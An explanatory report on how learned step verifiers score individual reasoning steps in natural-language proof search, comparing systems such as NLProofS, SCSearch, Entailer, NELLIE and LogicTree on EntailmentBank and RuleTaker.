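# Learned step verifiers in proof search, and whether pruning by score can guarantee sound reasoning

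## What is a step verifier, and what does it mean to search over proofs?

A step verifier is a trained model that scores a single step of reasoning. It takes a few premises and a conclusion and returns a number from 0 to 1 that estimates whether the conclusion follows. Researchers use step verifiers in programs that build arguments automatically. One model proposes next steps, the verifier scores them, and a search procedure uses the scores to choose which lines of argument to continue. Programs have proved theorems in formal logic since the 1950s by applying fixed rules to symbols. Researchers began using step verifiers when they wanted the same kind of proof in ordinary English, where nobody has a complete set of rules for what follows from what.

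### A proof made of sentences

*Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) presents a system called NLProofS. In one example, the system has to prove "Planting trees prevents soil from washing away." The sentences it may take as true include "Planting trees increases the amount of trees in an environment" and "Tree roots decrease / reduce soil erosion." From these two, NLProofS derives that planting trees decreases soil erosion. One more step, from soil erosion to soil washing away, would finish the proof.

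The sentence that the system has to prove is the hypothesis, and the sentences it may start from are the supporting facts. A proof step consists of one or more premises and the single conclusion drawn from them. Steps join up, because the conclusion of one can serve as a premise of another, and the result is a proof tree with supporting facts at its leaves and the hypothesis at its root. A poster by Yang and colleagues lays out a complete tree for the hypothesis "solar is a kind of renewable energy for heating homes":

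1. "Homes are buildings" and "energy is used for heating buildings" give "energy is used for heating homes."
2. "Solar is renewable" and "solar is a kind of energy" give "solar is a kind of renewable energy."
3. The conclusions of steps 1 and 2 together give the hypothesis.

The supporting facts also include a sentence about wind and one about coal, which the proof does not use. Before step 3, the system has only a partial proof, which contains some accepted steps but not yet the hypothesis.

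### Two collections of proofs

The soil example comes from EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 proof trees about grade-school science. Three trained annotators, graduate and undergraduate students, built the trees by working out how the correct answer to each exam question follows from simple facts (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021, *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*). Each tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole collection took about 600 paid hours. The trees contain 5,881 steps in total, an average of 3.2 each. Half have one or two steps, and the longest have 17. The task has three versions, in which a system receives either exactly the facts that the annotators used, 25 sentences that are mostly distractors, or a corpus of some 12,000 sentences.

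The annotators' standard for a step was deliberately loose. The conclusion had to be something that "a person would typically infer". The soil proof easily meets that standard, but it is not strictly valid, because neither premise states that the newly planted trees will have roots in the soil that would otherwise wash away.

RuleTaker avoids this looseness because Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, generated it with a program. The program draws up to 16 facts and 9 rules at random, a formal reasoner derives everything that follows from them, and templates turn the result into simple English. In one example, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, so Bob is green. General knowledge doesn't help answer such a question, and the formal reasoner gives an exact answer to every one. The questions need chains of up to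 five inferences. Researchers were still using both kinds of data in 2025. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) cuts EntailmentBank's trees into single steps for its experiments, and *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses problems from ProofWriter, a descendant of RuleTaker.

### Writing a proof in one pass or building it

A language model can write a whole proof tree as one line of text. EntailmentWriter, which Dalvi and colleagues trained on EntailmentBank, does this by naming the premises, joining them with "&", putting an arrow before each conclusion and ending with an arrow to a symbol for the hypothesis. The model can write that symbol at any point, even if the evidence is incomplete.

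The alternative is to generate one step, add its conclusion to the available sentences, and generate the next. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) built both kinds of system in *ProofWriter*. Their iterative version learns to produce one new sentence that follows by a single rule. It runs repeatedly, adding each new sentence to its input, until it outputs "None". The program then looks for the question among the conclusions. When training and test questions had the same range of depths, the iterative version scored almost the same as the one-pass version. One reason to build proofs stepwise anyway is that they record inferences the model actually made on the way to its answer, whereas a one-pass proof may not show how the model reached its answer. Yang and colleagues add that a model trained on single steps generalizes more easily to long proofs, since it can reuse what it has learned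 about short ones.

At each step of a proof, the program can choose which sentences to combine and which conclusion to draw from them. A greedy program always takes the first option and never goes back, while a search keeps alternatives, extends several partial proofs and compares them. NLProofS stores all the sentences and steps found so far in a single proof graph and extracts a finished proof from it at the end.

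### Valid steps and relevant steps

A step is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. It is relevant if it helps to reach the hypothesis. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the ways in which researchers judge machine reasoning, treat these as independent criteria (they call relevance "utility"), and the solar proof shows why. Here are three conclusions that a prover, the model that proposes steps, might draw from "homes are buildings" and "energy is used for heating buildings":

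| Conclusion | Follows from the premises? | Helps to reach the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy is used for heating homes | Yes | Yes |
| Homes are buildings that can be heated using energy | Yes | No |
| Solar is used for heating homes | No | It would, if it followed |

Neither premise mentions solar power. The term comes from the hypothesis, and taking terms from the hypothesis is the characteristic error of a prover that has it in its input. Yang and colleagues found another case in EntailmentWriter's output. The hypothesis was "The next new moon will occur on June 30." The premises were that a new moon is a phase of the moon, and that a phase occurs 28 days after the last time it occurred. EntailmentWriter concluded that "The next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2." Neither premise contains a date, but June 2 is 28 days before the date in the hypothesis. The rest of the proof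 is simple arithmetic and looks correct. NLProofS concluded only that the next new moon will occur 28 days after the last one, which is all that the premises support.

Training explains much of this. A model that learns to reproduce finished proofs learns that proofs end at the hypothesis, and it can produce that ending without reasoning its way there. In *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022) trained a one-pass model on EntailmentBank, then replaced some of the test hypotheses with ones that the facts do not support. The model wrote proofs for those too, and its confidence was close to useless as a check. For a randomly chosen pair of one provable and one unprovable hypothesis, its confidence was higher for the provable one about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

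One remedy is to hide the hypothesis from the prover, as Bostrom and colleagues did in their own system, SCSearch. Its step model receives only two sentences and writes what follows from them, so it cannot copy a date or a word from the hypothesis. The drawback is that most true consequences don't help prove the hypothesis. With 25 supporting facts there are already 300 pairs to combine, and every new conclusion adds at least 25 more, but SCSearch was limited to 20 steps. When it worked through the pairs in order, it reached 5.3% of the provable hypotheses.

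Bostrom and colleagues then used the hypothesis to help choose which pairs to combine, though still not to decide what to conclude from them. A trained ranking model that scored the pairs without seeing the hypothesis reached 7.9%. The same kind of model reached 47.4% with the hypothesis added to its input, and extra training of the step model brought the full system to 52.9%. This is good evidence that relevance is a separate problem from validity, because the difference between 7.9% and 47.4% comes from the choice of premises alone. It also fits the success of ProofWriter's iterative version, which can ignore the question while it reasons because RuleTaker's small worlds, unlike ordinary English sentences, have few enough consequences for a program to list them all.

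Hiding the hypothesis also does not make every step valid. Annotators who did not know which system had written a step judged 82% of SCSearch's steps valid, against 65% for the one-pass model. That is a real gain, but it leaves nearly one step in five wrong. In one case, the step model combined two unrelated premises, "Earthquake can change the earth's surface" and "In a short amount of time is similar to rapidly", and concluded that an earthquake changes the earth's surface rapidly.

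### What the verifier adds

NLProofS instead uses one model, the prover, to propose steps and another, the step verifier, to check them. The prover receives the hypothesis, so its proposals tend to be relevant. The verifier receives only the premises and conclusion of one step, so it doesn't receive the hypothesis except at the last step, where the hypothesis is the conclusion. When "June 2" appears in a conclusion without support from the premises, a good verifier gives the step a low score.

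The verifier learns from examples of valid and invalid steps. The valid ones come from human-written proofs, and a program makes invalid ones by altering them, for instance by removing a premise or swapping it for a distractor. For EntailmentBank, Yang and colleagues also included steps whose conclusion merely repeats a premise and labeled them invalid, because provers that get stuck tend to copy. In the soil example, EntailmentWriter just restated that planting trees increases the number of trees. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such a step is technically valid but not useful. A low step score in NLProofS can therefore mean either that the conclusion does not follow or that it adds nothing.

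Newer systems tend to check whether a step is valid separately from whether it is useful. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) translates each step into logic and uses a solver to confirm that the conclusion follows. It also has a separate check for whether the step makes any real progress. To create test material for judging reasoning, *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) uses a language model to write sentences that are mathematically true and sound as if they belong in a solution but contribute nothing to it.

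The verifier in NLProofS was a small model that only output a score. For each deduction, *VeryTrace* (2026) instead asks a large language model whether the claim follows from the given premises by the given rule. It leaves arithmetic to ordinary computation. In mathematics, a model that scores steps is usually called a process reward model.

Language models have become much better at proof since 2022, but they still tend to skip to the desired result. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for attacking open mathematical problems, reports that models often identified what they had to prove and then wrote "clearly, X holds" instead of proving the difficult part. Checking the final answer would not reliably expose this. In an example from *Beyond Correctness*, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, answered a ProofWriter problem correctly although two of its steps introduced unsupported information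 and another contradicted the premises. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that outside tests, people and software agents act on intermediate steps, so a wrong step can do damage even when the answer is right.

### Sound, complete and best-scoring

A procedure is sound if it accepts a conclusion only when the conclusion follows from the premises. It is complete if it finds a proof whenever one exists. (Philosophers also require a sound argument to have true premises. This report takes the premises as given, so soundness concerns only what the procedure does with them.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) ranks soundness higher. An incomplete program leaves some true statements unproved, while an unsound one can derive false conclusions from true premises.

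Search with a verifier brings in another property. Each proof gets a proof score, computed from its step scores (NLProofS takes the lowest), and the procedure may or may not return the best-scoring proof. This is a fact about the search and the numbers. It is quite possible to have any one of the three properties alone:

- **Sound only:** a program that rejects every hypothesis never accepts a wrong one, and never proves anything.
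- **Complete only:** a program that prints every tree anyone could build from the sentences, valid or not, will include a proof if there is one.
- **Best-scoring only:** a program can correctly return the highest-scoring of all its candidates when the winner contains the June 2 step and no candidate is a valid proof.

Traditional theorem provers also discard statements, such as a specific one when they already have a more general one. The Encyclopedia notes that doing this without restriction can make a prover incomplete. It does not affect soundness, because the remaining statements still came from rules that preserve truth. NLProofS has no such rules. Its prover can propose any sentence as a conclusion, and the only checks on a proposed step before it enters a finished proof are a filter for malformed steps and the scores.

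The verifier's two kinds of error therefore have different effects. A search can become unsound if the verifier gives an invalid step a high score (false acceptance). Some searches also prune, meaning they drop a candidate or a partial proof because of its score, and these can become incomplete if the verifier gives a valid step a low score (false rejection). Even without a verifier error, a search can miss a proof because the prover never proposed one of its steps.

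## How does a verifier guide the search for a proof?

When the prover in NLProofS derives the same sentence in more than one way, the proof graph keeps only the highest-scoring derivation. The verifier guides the search by supplying part of that score, but it doesn't affect which partial proof the prover works on next. Its usefulness depends on which errors it has learned to score low and on how the search uses the scores.

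### Training the verifier on damaged steps

Yang and colleagues built the verifier from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model suited to classifying text rather than writing it. They fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, to tell valid proof steps from invalid ones. It takes as input the premises in random order, followed by the conclusion. Shuffling the premises discourages the model from relying on their order, which doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows.

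The valid examples are steps from the reference proofs, and the invalid ones are damaged versions of them. The table shows the four kinds of damage, using a step from the solar proof and one from the RuleTaker problem about Bob:

| Damage | Premises | Conclusion | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a premise | Homes are buildings | Energy is used for heating homes | Both |
| Swap a premise for a distractor | Homes are buildings; solar is a kind of energy | Energy is used for heating homes | Both |
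| Copy a premise as the conclusion | Homes are buildings; energy is used for heating buildings | Homes are buildings | EntailmentBank only |
| Negate the conclusion | Bob is big; big people are rough | Bob is not rough | RuleTaker only |

The program uses BM25, a standard search formula that ranks sentences by the words they share with a query, to find distractors among the supporting facts. The substitute premise therefore tends to be about a similar subject, which makes the example harder than a random sentence would.

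In the first two rows, the conclusion is still the one from the reference proof, but the premises no longer support it. Such examples help the verifier learn to catch the "June 2" step, whose conclusion contains a date that no premise mentions, but they are less useful for learning to catch a conclusion that misuses the right premises. The RuleTaker verifier sees one kind of such error, made by negating the conclusion. On EntailmentBank, the program changes a conclusion only by replacing it with a copy of a premise, so the verifier gets no examples in which all the premises are present but the conclusion reverses a relation, gets a number wrong or turns "some" into "all". Provers do make such errors. From premises about offspring who inherit a scar on the knee from their parents, the step model of Bostrom and colleagues concluded that "Parents will inherit a scar on both knees."

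Some of the damaged steps are still reasonable inferences. If the program removes "homes are buildings" from the solar step, the step now infers "energy is used for heating homes" from "energy is used for heating buildings". Anyone who knows what a home is would accept that, and EntailmentBank's standard is what a person would typically infer, but the program still labels the step invalid. Examples like this teach the verifier to give low scores to steps that rely on an unstated but obvious fact, which probably leads it to reject some valid steps.

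None of the invalid examples comes from a prover, although the verifier has to catch a prover's mistakes. In *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, Dalvi, Tafjord and Clark (2022) instead had an early version of their own system write proofs for wrong answers to EntailmentBank's exam questions. In their example, the proof concludes that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. At least three crowdworkers judged each proof, marking separately whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed. In the rabbit proof, the conclusion follows but a premise is false. This produced 3,391 labeled inferences, 1,564 of them invalid. Human labels cost more than a program's, and these cover only one early model's mistakes. They still suit the verifier's job better, because a model actually made those mistakes.

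### From step scores to a proof score

The search doesn't use the verifier's score on its own. The prover also attaches a number to each step it proposes, namely the likelihood that it assigned to the text of the step while generating it. NLProofS averages the two:

step score = (verifier's score + prover's likelihood) / 2

The likelihood measures how well a step fits what the prover has learned to write at that point in a proof. A step that jumps straight to the hypothesis can therefore have a high likelihood without any support from its premises. If the verifier gives such a step 0 and the prover gives it 1, the step score is 0.5. A valid step that the prover found very unlikely also gets 0.5, and the rest of the search treats the two steps alike. The step score is therefore not a pure measure of validity, even if the verifier makes no errors. Yang and colleagues nevertheless got more correct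 proofs on EntailmentBank by combining the two numbers than by using either alone, although on RuleTaker the verifier's score was enough.

Sentences have scores too. The supporting facts score 1, because the system takes them as given. If a step *s* derives the sentence *u* from the premises *v*₁, …, *v*ₗ, then

score(*u*) = min(score(*s*), score(*v*₁), …, score(*v*ₗ))

A sentence that no step has derived yet scores 0. The proof score is the score of the hypothesis. Each premise's score is the minimum score of the steps used to derive it, so the proof score is the lowest step score in the tree.

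Other rules would rank proofs differently. If a proof has nine steps scored 0.95 and one scored 0.1, the average is 0.865, which obscures the bad step, while the minimum is 0.1. Multiplying the scores would also reveal the bad step, but the product falls as a proof gets longer. Ten steps scored 0.9 have a product of 0.35 and a minimum of 0.9. The minimum doesn't penalize length, even though ten fairly doubtful steps give more chances for an error than one. Yang and colleagues present the minimum as one simple option and leave the comparison with other rules to future work.

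### The search, line by line

The search algorithm in NLProofS works on a proof graph, in which each step has arrows coming in from its premises and one arrow going out to its conclusion. Each sentence appears only once and has at most one step leading to it, so the graph holds at most one proof of each sentence. A paraphrase of an earlier conclusion counts as a new sentence, with its own proof.

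In **lines 1–3**, the prover greedily generates a complete proof, which becomes the initial graph, and the program creates an empty list for the partial proofs it explores. The search could begin without a greedy proof, with the hypothesis scored 0, but starting with one gives the search a score to beat. Yang and colleagues point out that this score can also be used to prune unpromising paths, though the pseudocode has no separate line for that.

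**Lines 4–6** start each search round by sampling a partial proof from the graph. The prover can't use the whole graph because it was trained on partial proof trees, and a graph may contain several competing lines of argument. The program goes through the graph's sentences, starting nearest the hypothesis and working back towards the facts, and adds each sentence not yet in the sample with probability 1/2. When it adds a sentence, it also adds everything used to derive it in the graph, so the sample never contains a conclusion without its proof. It then records the sample so that it doesn't use it twice.

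The coin is fair regardless of the scores, so a conclusion scored 0.2 is as likely to be selected as one scored 0.9. The verifier therefore doesn't steer the prover toward promising conclusions.

The random samples suit the prover because Yang and colleagues trained it on similar ones. To train it on a given step, they gave it a partial proof that included everything the step depends on but left out the step itself and anything that depends on it. They chose at random which other steps to include. For example, when they trained it to derive "energy is used for heating homes", the partial proof sometimes included "solar is a kind of renewable energy" and sometimes didn't.

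In **line 7**, the prover proposes several next steps using beam search, a method that keeps several of the most likely partial texts as it generates. The program discards malformed proposals, such as a step that cites a conclusion missing from the partial proof. Beam search tends to produce similar candidates, and it can even list the same step twice with the premises in a different order. Yang and colleagues regard this as a limitation, arguing that the prover needs coverage and diversity more than precision because the verifier can filter out bad steps.

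In **lines 8–9**, the verifier scores each proposal separately, and the program averages that score with the prover's likelihood before the proposal can change the graph.

**Line 10** updates the graph. For each proposal, the program uses the minimum rule to compute a tentative score for the conclusion. There are three cases:

- If the conclusion is not in the graph, the program adds it with the tentative score.
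- If it is in the graph with a lower score, the new step replaces the old one.
- If it is in the graph with an equal or higher score, nothing changes.

After a replacement, the program passes the higher score on to every sentence that depends on the conclusion, by recomputing their minimums.

In the first case of the pseudocode, the prover adds a new conclusion to the graph whatever its score. Even a conclusion that scores 0.05 can later serve as a premise. Anything derived from it will score at most 0.05, though, so the conclusion can't be part of a high-scoring proof unless the prover finds a better way to derive it. The prover drops a proposal only when the graph already has a proof of the same sentence that scores at least as well.

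**Lines 11–13** start another round if the last one changed the graph and stop the search otherwise. The search may stop too early, because each round tries the prover's proposals for only one partial proof, and a different partial proof might still have led to an improvement.

Line 14 extracts the answer, which is the hypothesis and everything it is derived from in the graph. Despite the many replacements, the minimum rule ensures that no sentence can be its own ancestor.

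### How a better proof replaces the first one

The table gives a small example with four supporting facts, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each with a score of 1, and a hypothesis *h*. The greedy proof consists of the first two steps, and the search later finds the other two.

| Step | Step score | Score of the conclusion | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* → *i1* | 0.9 | min(0.9, 1, 1) = 0.9 | *i1* enters |
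| *i1*, *c* → *h* | 0.4 | min(0.4, 0.9, 1) = 0.4 | *h* goes from 0 to 0.4 |
| *a*, *d* → *i2* | 0.8 | min(0.8, 1, 1) = 0.8 | *i2* enters |
| *i2*, *c* → *h* | 0.7 | min(0.7, 0.8, 1) = 0.7 | *h* goes from 0.4 to 0.7, and its old step disappears |

The program extracts the proof that derives *i2* from *a* and *d*, and then *h* from *i2* and *c*. The sentence *i1* is still in the graph, but the final proof does not use it.

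The first step of the losing proof scored 0.9, higher than the 0.8 for the first step of the winning proof. A program that picked the best-scoring first step and never went back would have chosen *i1* and finished with a score of 0.4. NLProofS avoids this because it can keep both *i1* and *i2* in the graph until the prover has tried to build on each.

The search could still have missed the better proof. The prover can propose the last step only if it receives a partial proof that contains *i2*. Once both intermediate conclusions are in the graph, the coin tosses can select neither, either one or both. If they select neither, the prover might just propose the steps to *i1* and *i2* again, with the same scores. The graph wouldn't change, so the search would stop with *h* at 0.4, one step short of the proof that would raise it to 0.7.

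The step scores also don't show how each model scored a step. The step that scored 0.4 could have received 0.1 from the verifier and 0.7 from the prover, as one would expect for an unsupported leap to the hypothesis. It could equally have received 0.7 from the verifier and 0.1 from the prover. In that case, the search replaced a step that the verifier scored quite high, and the verifier's score for the replacement, which scored 0.7 overall, might be even higher or much lower.

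Replacing the step to the hypothesis *h* requires no propagation, because nothing depends on *h*. To see when propagation is needed, suppose that the step from *i2* and *c* to *h* had scored 0.9. The score of *h* would then be 0.8, limited by the score of *i2*. If the prover later derived *i2* from *b* and *d* with a step score of 0.95, the score of *i2* would rise to 0.95. The program would then recompute the score of *h* as min(0.9, 0.95, 1) = 0.9, even though the last step to *h* had not changed.

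### Working backwards and committing early

Dalvi, Tafjord and Clark use their verifier in a backward search, which starts at the hypothesis and looks for premises that would support it, then for premises that would support those. A single language model proposes several sets of premises, scores each premise for truth, and scores the inference from the premises to the conclusion. The program discards any set with a score below 0.5 and keeps only the best of the remaining sets.

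The model supplies the premises from what it learned in training, since the system starts with no list of supporting facts. A branch ends when the model is more confident in its direct judgment of a statement than in the best argument it can find for it, so the leaves of the tree are only statements that the model scores as true. The system also uses its scores to answer multiple-choice questions, by building a proof for each option and choosing the option whose proof scores highest. In NLProofS a false acceptance can produce a bad proof of the given hypothesis, but here it can also make the system choose a false hypothesis.

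Dalvi and colleagues score a step by averaging the scores of its premises and multiplying the result by the score of the inference. They found that this worked better than multiplying all the scores together, probably because the average is less affected by noisy scores. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022), a later account of the system under that new name, returned to the product. The choice matters a good deal when one premise is weak. With premises at 0.95 and 0.55 and an inference at 0.95, the averaging rule gives 0.71 and the product gives 0.50. Taking the minimum, as NLProofS does, would give 0.55.

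In Entailer, each statement has a direct score, which reflects whether the model answers "yes" when asked if the statement is true, and a proof score, which comes from the premises below it. The statement's score is the higher of the two. If looking for premises doesn't raise that score, the program prunes the attempt and leaves the statement as a leaf. A statement with a direct score of 0.6 would therefore lose the proof just described, which scores 0.50. If the weak premise then turned out to have a good proof of its own that raised its score to 0.9, the product would be 0.81 and the program would keep the whole branch.

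Yang and colleagues criticize the approach of Dalvi and colleagues for making "a greedy local decision". The criticism is fair, though the problem differs from the one with *i1*. In Entailer, a premise never scores less than its direct score, so a poor search below it can't lower the score of the proof above. But the program can miss a strong proof that would have raised a premise's score. It drops the premise before looking for that proof if the premise's direct score is below 0.5 or another set of premises scores slightly higher.

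### Returning to the alternatives

Backward search can backtrack instead of choosing greedily. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) does this using Prolog, a logic programming language that automatically returns to earlier choices when one fails. NELLIE also answers multiple-choice questions, but every proof must end in statements from a collection of about 9,000 science facts. To prove a statement, it first looks for a stored fact that entails it. If there is none, a language model proposes about 100 pairs of premises that might together entail the statement, and NELLIE tries to prove those premises in the same way, to a depth of at most five.

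Several trained models filter these pairs. Each pair must score at least 0.7 from the models that assess the inference, and each premise must score at least 0.5 from a model that assesses whether it is true. The proof score is again a minimum, taken over the inference scores and the scores for how well each leaf matches its stored fact. Once NELLIE has found one proof, it compares the score of each new inference with the score of that proof before trying to prove the new premises. If the inference doesn't score higher, NELLIE skips the pair, because a proof can't score higher than any inference in it.

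NELLIE searches more persistently than Dalvi and colleagues' system, but not exhaustively. If it can match both premises of a pair directly to stored facts, it returns the proofs found this way and doesn't search deeper, even if a longer proof would score higher. It also stops after 180 seconds on each answer option.

Weir and colleagues ran about 300 trials to tune their settings and found that two mattered most. One was the filters' threshold for entailment, which let through many bad proofs when it was too low and left no proofs at all when it was too high. The other controlled how varied the language model's proposals were, which fits Yang and colleagues' remark about coverage.

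Some errors got through even at the chosen threshold. NELLIE concluded that planting a tree will have a negative effect on an ecosystem because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can have a negative effect on an ecosystem. Both premises are true and together contain almost every word of the conclusion, but the inference changes "can" to "will" and assumes that what is true of some human activities is true of planting trees. Removing or swapping premises, as was done to train the NLProofS verifier, would not produce an example like this. In another proof, about cutting wood, NELLIE supported "saw requires light" with the stored fact "seeing requires light".

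### Scoring before there is a conclusion

SCSearch, the system of Bostrom and colleagues that hides the hypothesis from its step model, also uses a learned score, but it scores pairs of premises before drawing any conclusion from them. The program keeps all the available pairs in a queue and takes the one with the highest score. The step model writes one conclusion from that pair, and the program pairs this conclusion with every other sentence and adds the new pairs to the queue. The score can indicate that two sentences are worth combining, but not whether the resulting conclusion follows, because the step model hasn't written it yet.

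One of the simpler scores that Bostrom and colleagues tried treats the likelihood of a copy as a rough sign that two premises don't fit together. It guided the search poorly when there were many distractors, because it doesn't measure which pairs lead towards the hypothesis.

SCSearch ends when a separate model gives a probability above 0.81 that a new conclusion entails the hypothesis. Bostrom and colleagues chose a strict threshold because they considered false successes worse than missed ones. For example, the model did not accept "Sugar is soluble in water" as grounds for saying that sugar cubes dissolve in water. The model checks only the step from the final conclusion to the hypothesis, and no model checks the earlier steps.

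Invalid conclusions therefore remain available as premises for later steps. The sentence about parents who inherit scars came from a premise that was already garbled: "Offspring will inherit a scar on both knees except not both knees." Bostrom and colleagues found that their step model seldom confused who does what to whom unless a premise was already faulty. In NLProofS, a low score for the garbled sentence would have limited the score of every conclusion derived from it. This works only if the verifier gives the first error a low score, because a later step can be valid given its bad premise.

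A proof search that prompts a language model can do without a trained score. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) describes such a system for problems like those in RuleTaker, where the facts and rules are explicit. The program takes a given fact and asks a language model which rules apply to it, then asks the model to carry out a single derivation with each rule. If a rule needs another fact, the program prompts the model to look for it among everything known so far. The program follows one line of reasoning as far as it goes, then backs up and tries the next. It orders the facts and rules by simple grammatical and word-overlap measures, without a language model. For example, to decide whether Kevin is uncomfortable, it first tries rules that conclude that someone is uncomfortable.

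LogicTree's "verification" component checks whether a newly derived fact matches or contradicts the hypothesis, much like the last check in SCSearch. Unlike NLProofS, LogicTree has no component that rates the derivation. It relies instead on making each derivation so small, with one rule and only the facts it needs, that the language model is likely to get it right. This approach is more plausible for explicit rules than for EntailmentBank's loosely worded science sentences, where the model would first have to decide what counts as a rule.

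LogicTree also differs in how it treats repeated conclusions. If a branch derives a fact that the system already has, LogicTree marks the branch as a dead end. This prevents circular reasoning and saves work, but it also keeps the first derivation of a fact, however poor. Without scores, LogicTree has no basis for preferring a second one. It also stops once it settles the hypothesis, so if it found the greedy proof from the earlier example first, it would return that proof and never reach *i2*.

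## How much does the verifier improve results on entailment benchmarks?

The verifier's benefit in NLProofS depends heavily on the benchmark. On EntailmentBank, verifier-guided proof search raised the share of fully correct proofs by about 1.5 percentage points, roughly as much as results varied between training runs. On RuleTaker, which unlike EntailmentBank includes hypotheses that have no proof, the system got 99.3% of answers right with the verifier's score and 67.0% without it.

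### The 2022 results

Yang and colleagues tested NLProofS on EntailmentBank's 340 test questions. A generated proof counted as correct only if its supporting facts, the premises of every step and its intermediate conclusions all matched the annotators' tree. The table gives the percentage of exact matches in each version of the task.

| System | Only the needed facts | 25 sentences, with distractors | Corpus of 12,000 sentences |
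|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | 33.5 | 20.9 | 2.4 |
| EntailmentWriter, larger model | 35.3 | 25.6 | 2.9 |
| MetGen | 36.5 | 27.7 | 8.6 |
| NLProofS | 38.9 | 33.3 | 6.9 |

MetGen, another system from 2022, also builds proofs step by step but has no verifier. Its developers trained it on extra data from Wikipedia and also labeled 400 EntailmentBank steps by type of reasoning. All the systems used a 737-million-parameter version of the language model T5, except the larger EntailmentWriter, which has 11 billion parameters.

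NLProofS had its biggest lead when the facts included distractors. It did worse than MetGen on the full corpus, where each system worked from 25 retrieved sentences. NLProofS reused the sentences retrieved by Dalvi and colleagues, who found that this retrieval step returned only 66.1% of the needed sentences on average, and a verifier can't supply the missing ones.

### Where the gain came from

NLProofS beat the EntailmentWriter of the same size by 12.4 points with distractors, but the two systems differ in much more than the verifier. To separate the causes, Yang and colleagues removed parts of NLProofS and reran the test. They trained each version five times, and the ± figures are standard deviations across those runs.

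| Version | Exact match (%) | All facts match (%) | All steps match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33.3 ± 1.5 | 58.8 | 34.4 |
| No verifier score | 31.9 ± 1.3 | 55.8 | 33.8 |
| No prover likelihood | 29.7 ± 0.8 | 57.8 | 30.4 |
| No search | 31.8 ± 1.4 | 56.5 | 33.7 |
| No search, whole proof in one pass | 27.1 ± 1.5 | 45.6 | 29.7 |

The last row is essentially EntailmentWriter rebuilt in Yang and colleagues' code, and it already scores 6.2 points more than the original. Generating the proof step by step adds 4.7 points to that score, and verifier-guided search adds the final 1.5.

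Search yielded about five more proofs out of 340. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, so the gain is probably real, but the runs don't rule out zero gain. Scores for facts, steps and conclusions also improved slightly. Search doubled the average time per question, from 2.2 to 4.4 seconds.

Without the verifier's score, the search ranked proofs by the prover's likelihood alone and did no better than a system with no search, so the small gain seems to depend on the verifier. But using the verifier's score alone gave 29.7%, which is worse than not searching.

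The other columns suggest why. Using only the verifier's score, the search found the right facts almost as often as the full system, but its steps matched the annotators' much less often. It often combined the right facts differently. Some of these arrangements were probably invalid, and others may have been good proofs that the annotators didn't write. The prover's likelihood favors the annotators' arrangement because the prover learned by imitating their proofs.

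### One proof among several

Dalvi and colleagues knew that a hypothesis could have more than one valid proof. To score proofs automatically, they treated the annotators' tree as the only valid one, allowing only changes in the order of its steps. They considered this reasonable when the system receives only a few sentences, since those rarely allow a different proof.

Even a few sentences can be arranged into a proof in several ways. Suppose an annotator derives the hypothesis from facts *a*, *b* and *c* in a single step, while a system combines *a* with *b* and then adds *c*. The system's proof would get full marks for its facts but zero for its steps.

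Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 of EntailmentWriter's proofs by hand, in the version of the task without distractors, and judged 58% correct. The automatic score was 35.6%, so on these figures the metric misses about two in five correct proofs. It probably misses long proofs most often, because they can be arranged in more ways. Yang and colleagues therefore compared short and long proofs by whether their facts matched those in the reference proofs. On that measure, search helped more with long proofs than with short ones.

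The metric can also accept conclusions that it should reject. It compares intermediate conclusions using BLEURT, a trained model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, and accepts any score above 0.28. On 300 examples that Dalvi and colleagues had scored by hand, BLEURT's specificity was 0.80, so it accepted about one in five of the conclusions that people had rejected. A proof scored as an exact match can therefore still contain invalid steps.

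### Checking steps by hand

Yang and colleagues also judged whether individual steps were valid, without requiring them to match a reference. In samples of 100 steps per system, they judged 43% of steps valid for EntailmentWriter, 65% for NLProofS without search, and 77% for the full NLProofS.

This is a more direct test of the verifier, which is meant to recognize valid steps rather than reproduce the annotators' trees. Verifier-guided search adds 12 points here, compared with 1.5 in exact matches. However, the samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gain runs from about 0 to 24. The larger part of the improvement, 22 points, came before the verifier was used.

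An earlier analysis of EntailmentWriter makes it plausible that the verifier helped. Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from proofs that had failed to match the reference proofs. Of the faulty steps, 41% merely repeated a premise. In another 47%, the conclusion didn't follow from the step's premises because the model had used information from elsewhere in its input. The NLProofS verifier is trained on examples of much the same two errors.

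Percentages like these are hard to compare between studies. Bostrom and colleagues found a gap of 17 points between SCSearch and a one-pass model, while the gap between NLProofS and EntailmentWriter was 34 points. The studies used different models and samples, and their annotators may also have judged validity differently.

### Is the prover or the verifier the bottleneck?

To find out which component limited NLProofS more, Yang and colleagues gave each one access to the reference proofs. They called these versions oracles and tested them on the validation set, with distractors:

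| Version | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prover and verifier | 37.1 |
| Oracle verifier | 37.9 |
| Oracle prover | 66.3 |
| Both oracles | 75.2 |

The oracle prover makes the usual proposals and adds every reference step whose premises are already available. Using the oracle prover alone raised the score by 29.2 points. The oracle verifier always gives reference steps a score of 1. It added only 0.8 points with the ordinary prover, which often failed to propose those steps, and 8.9 points with the oracle prover.

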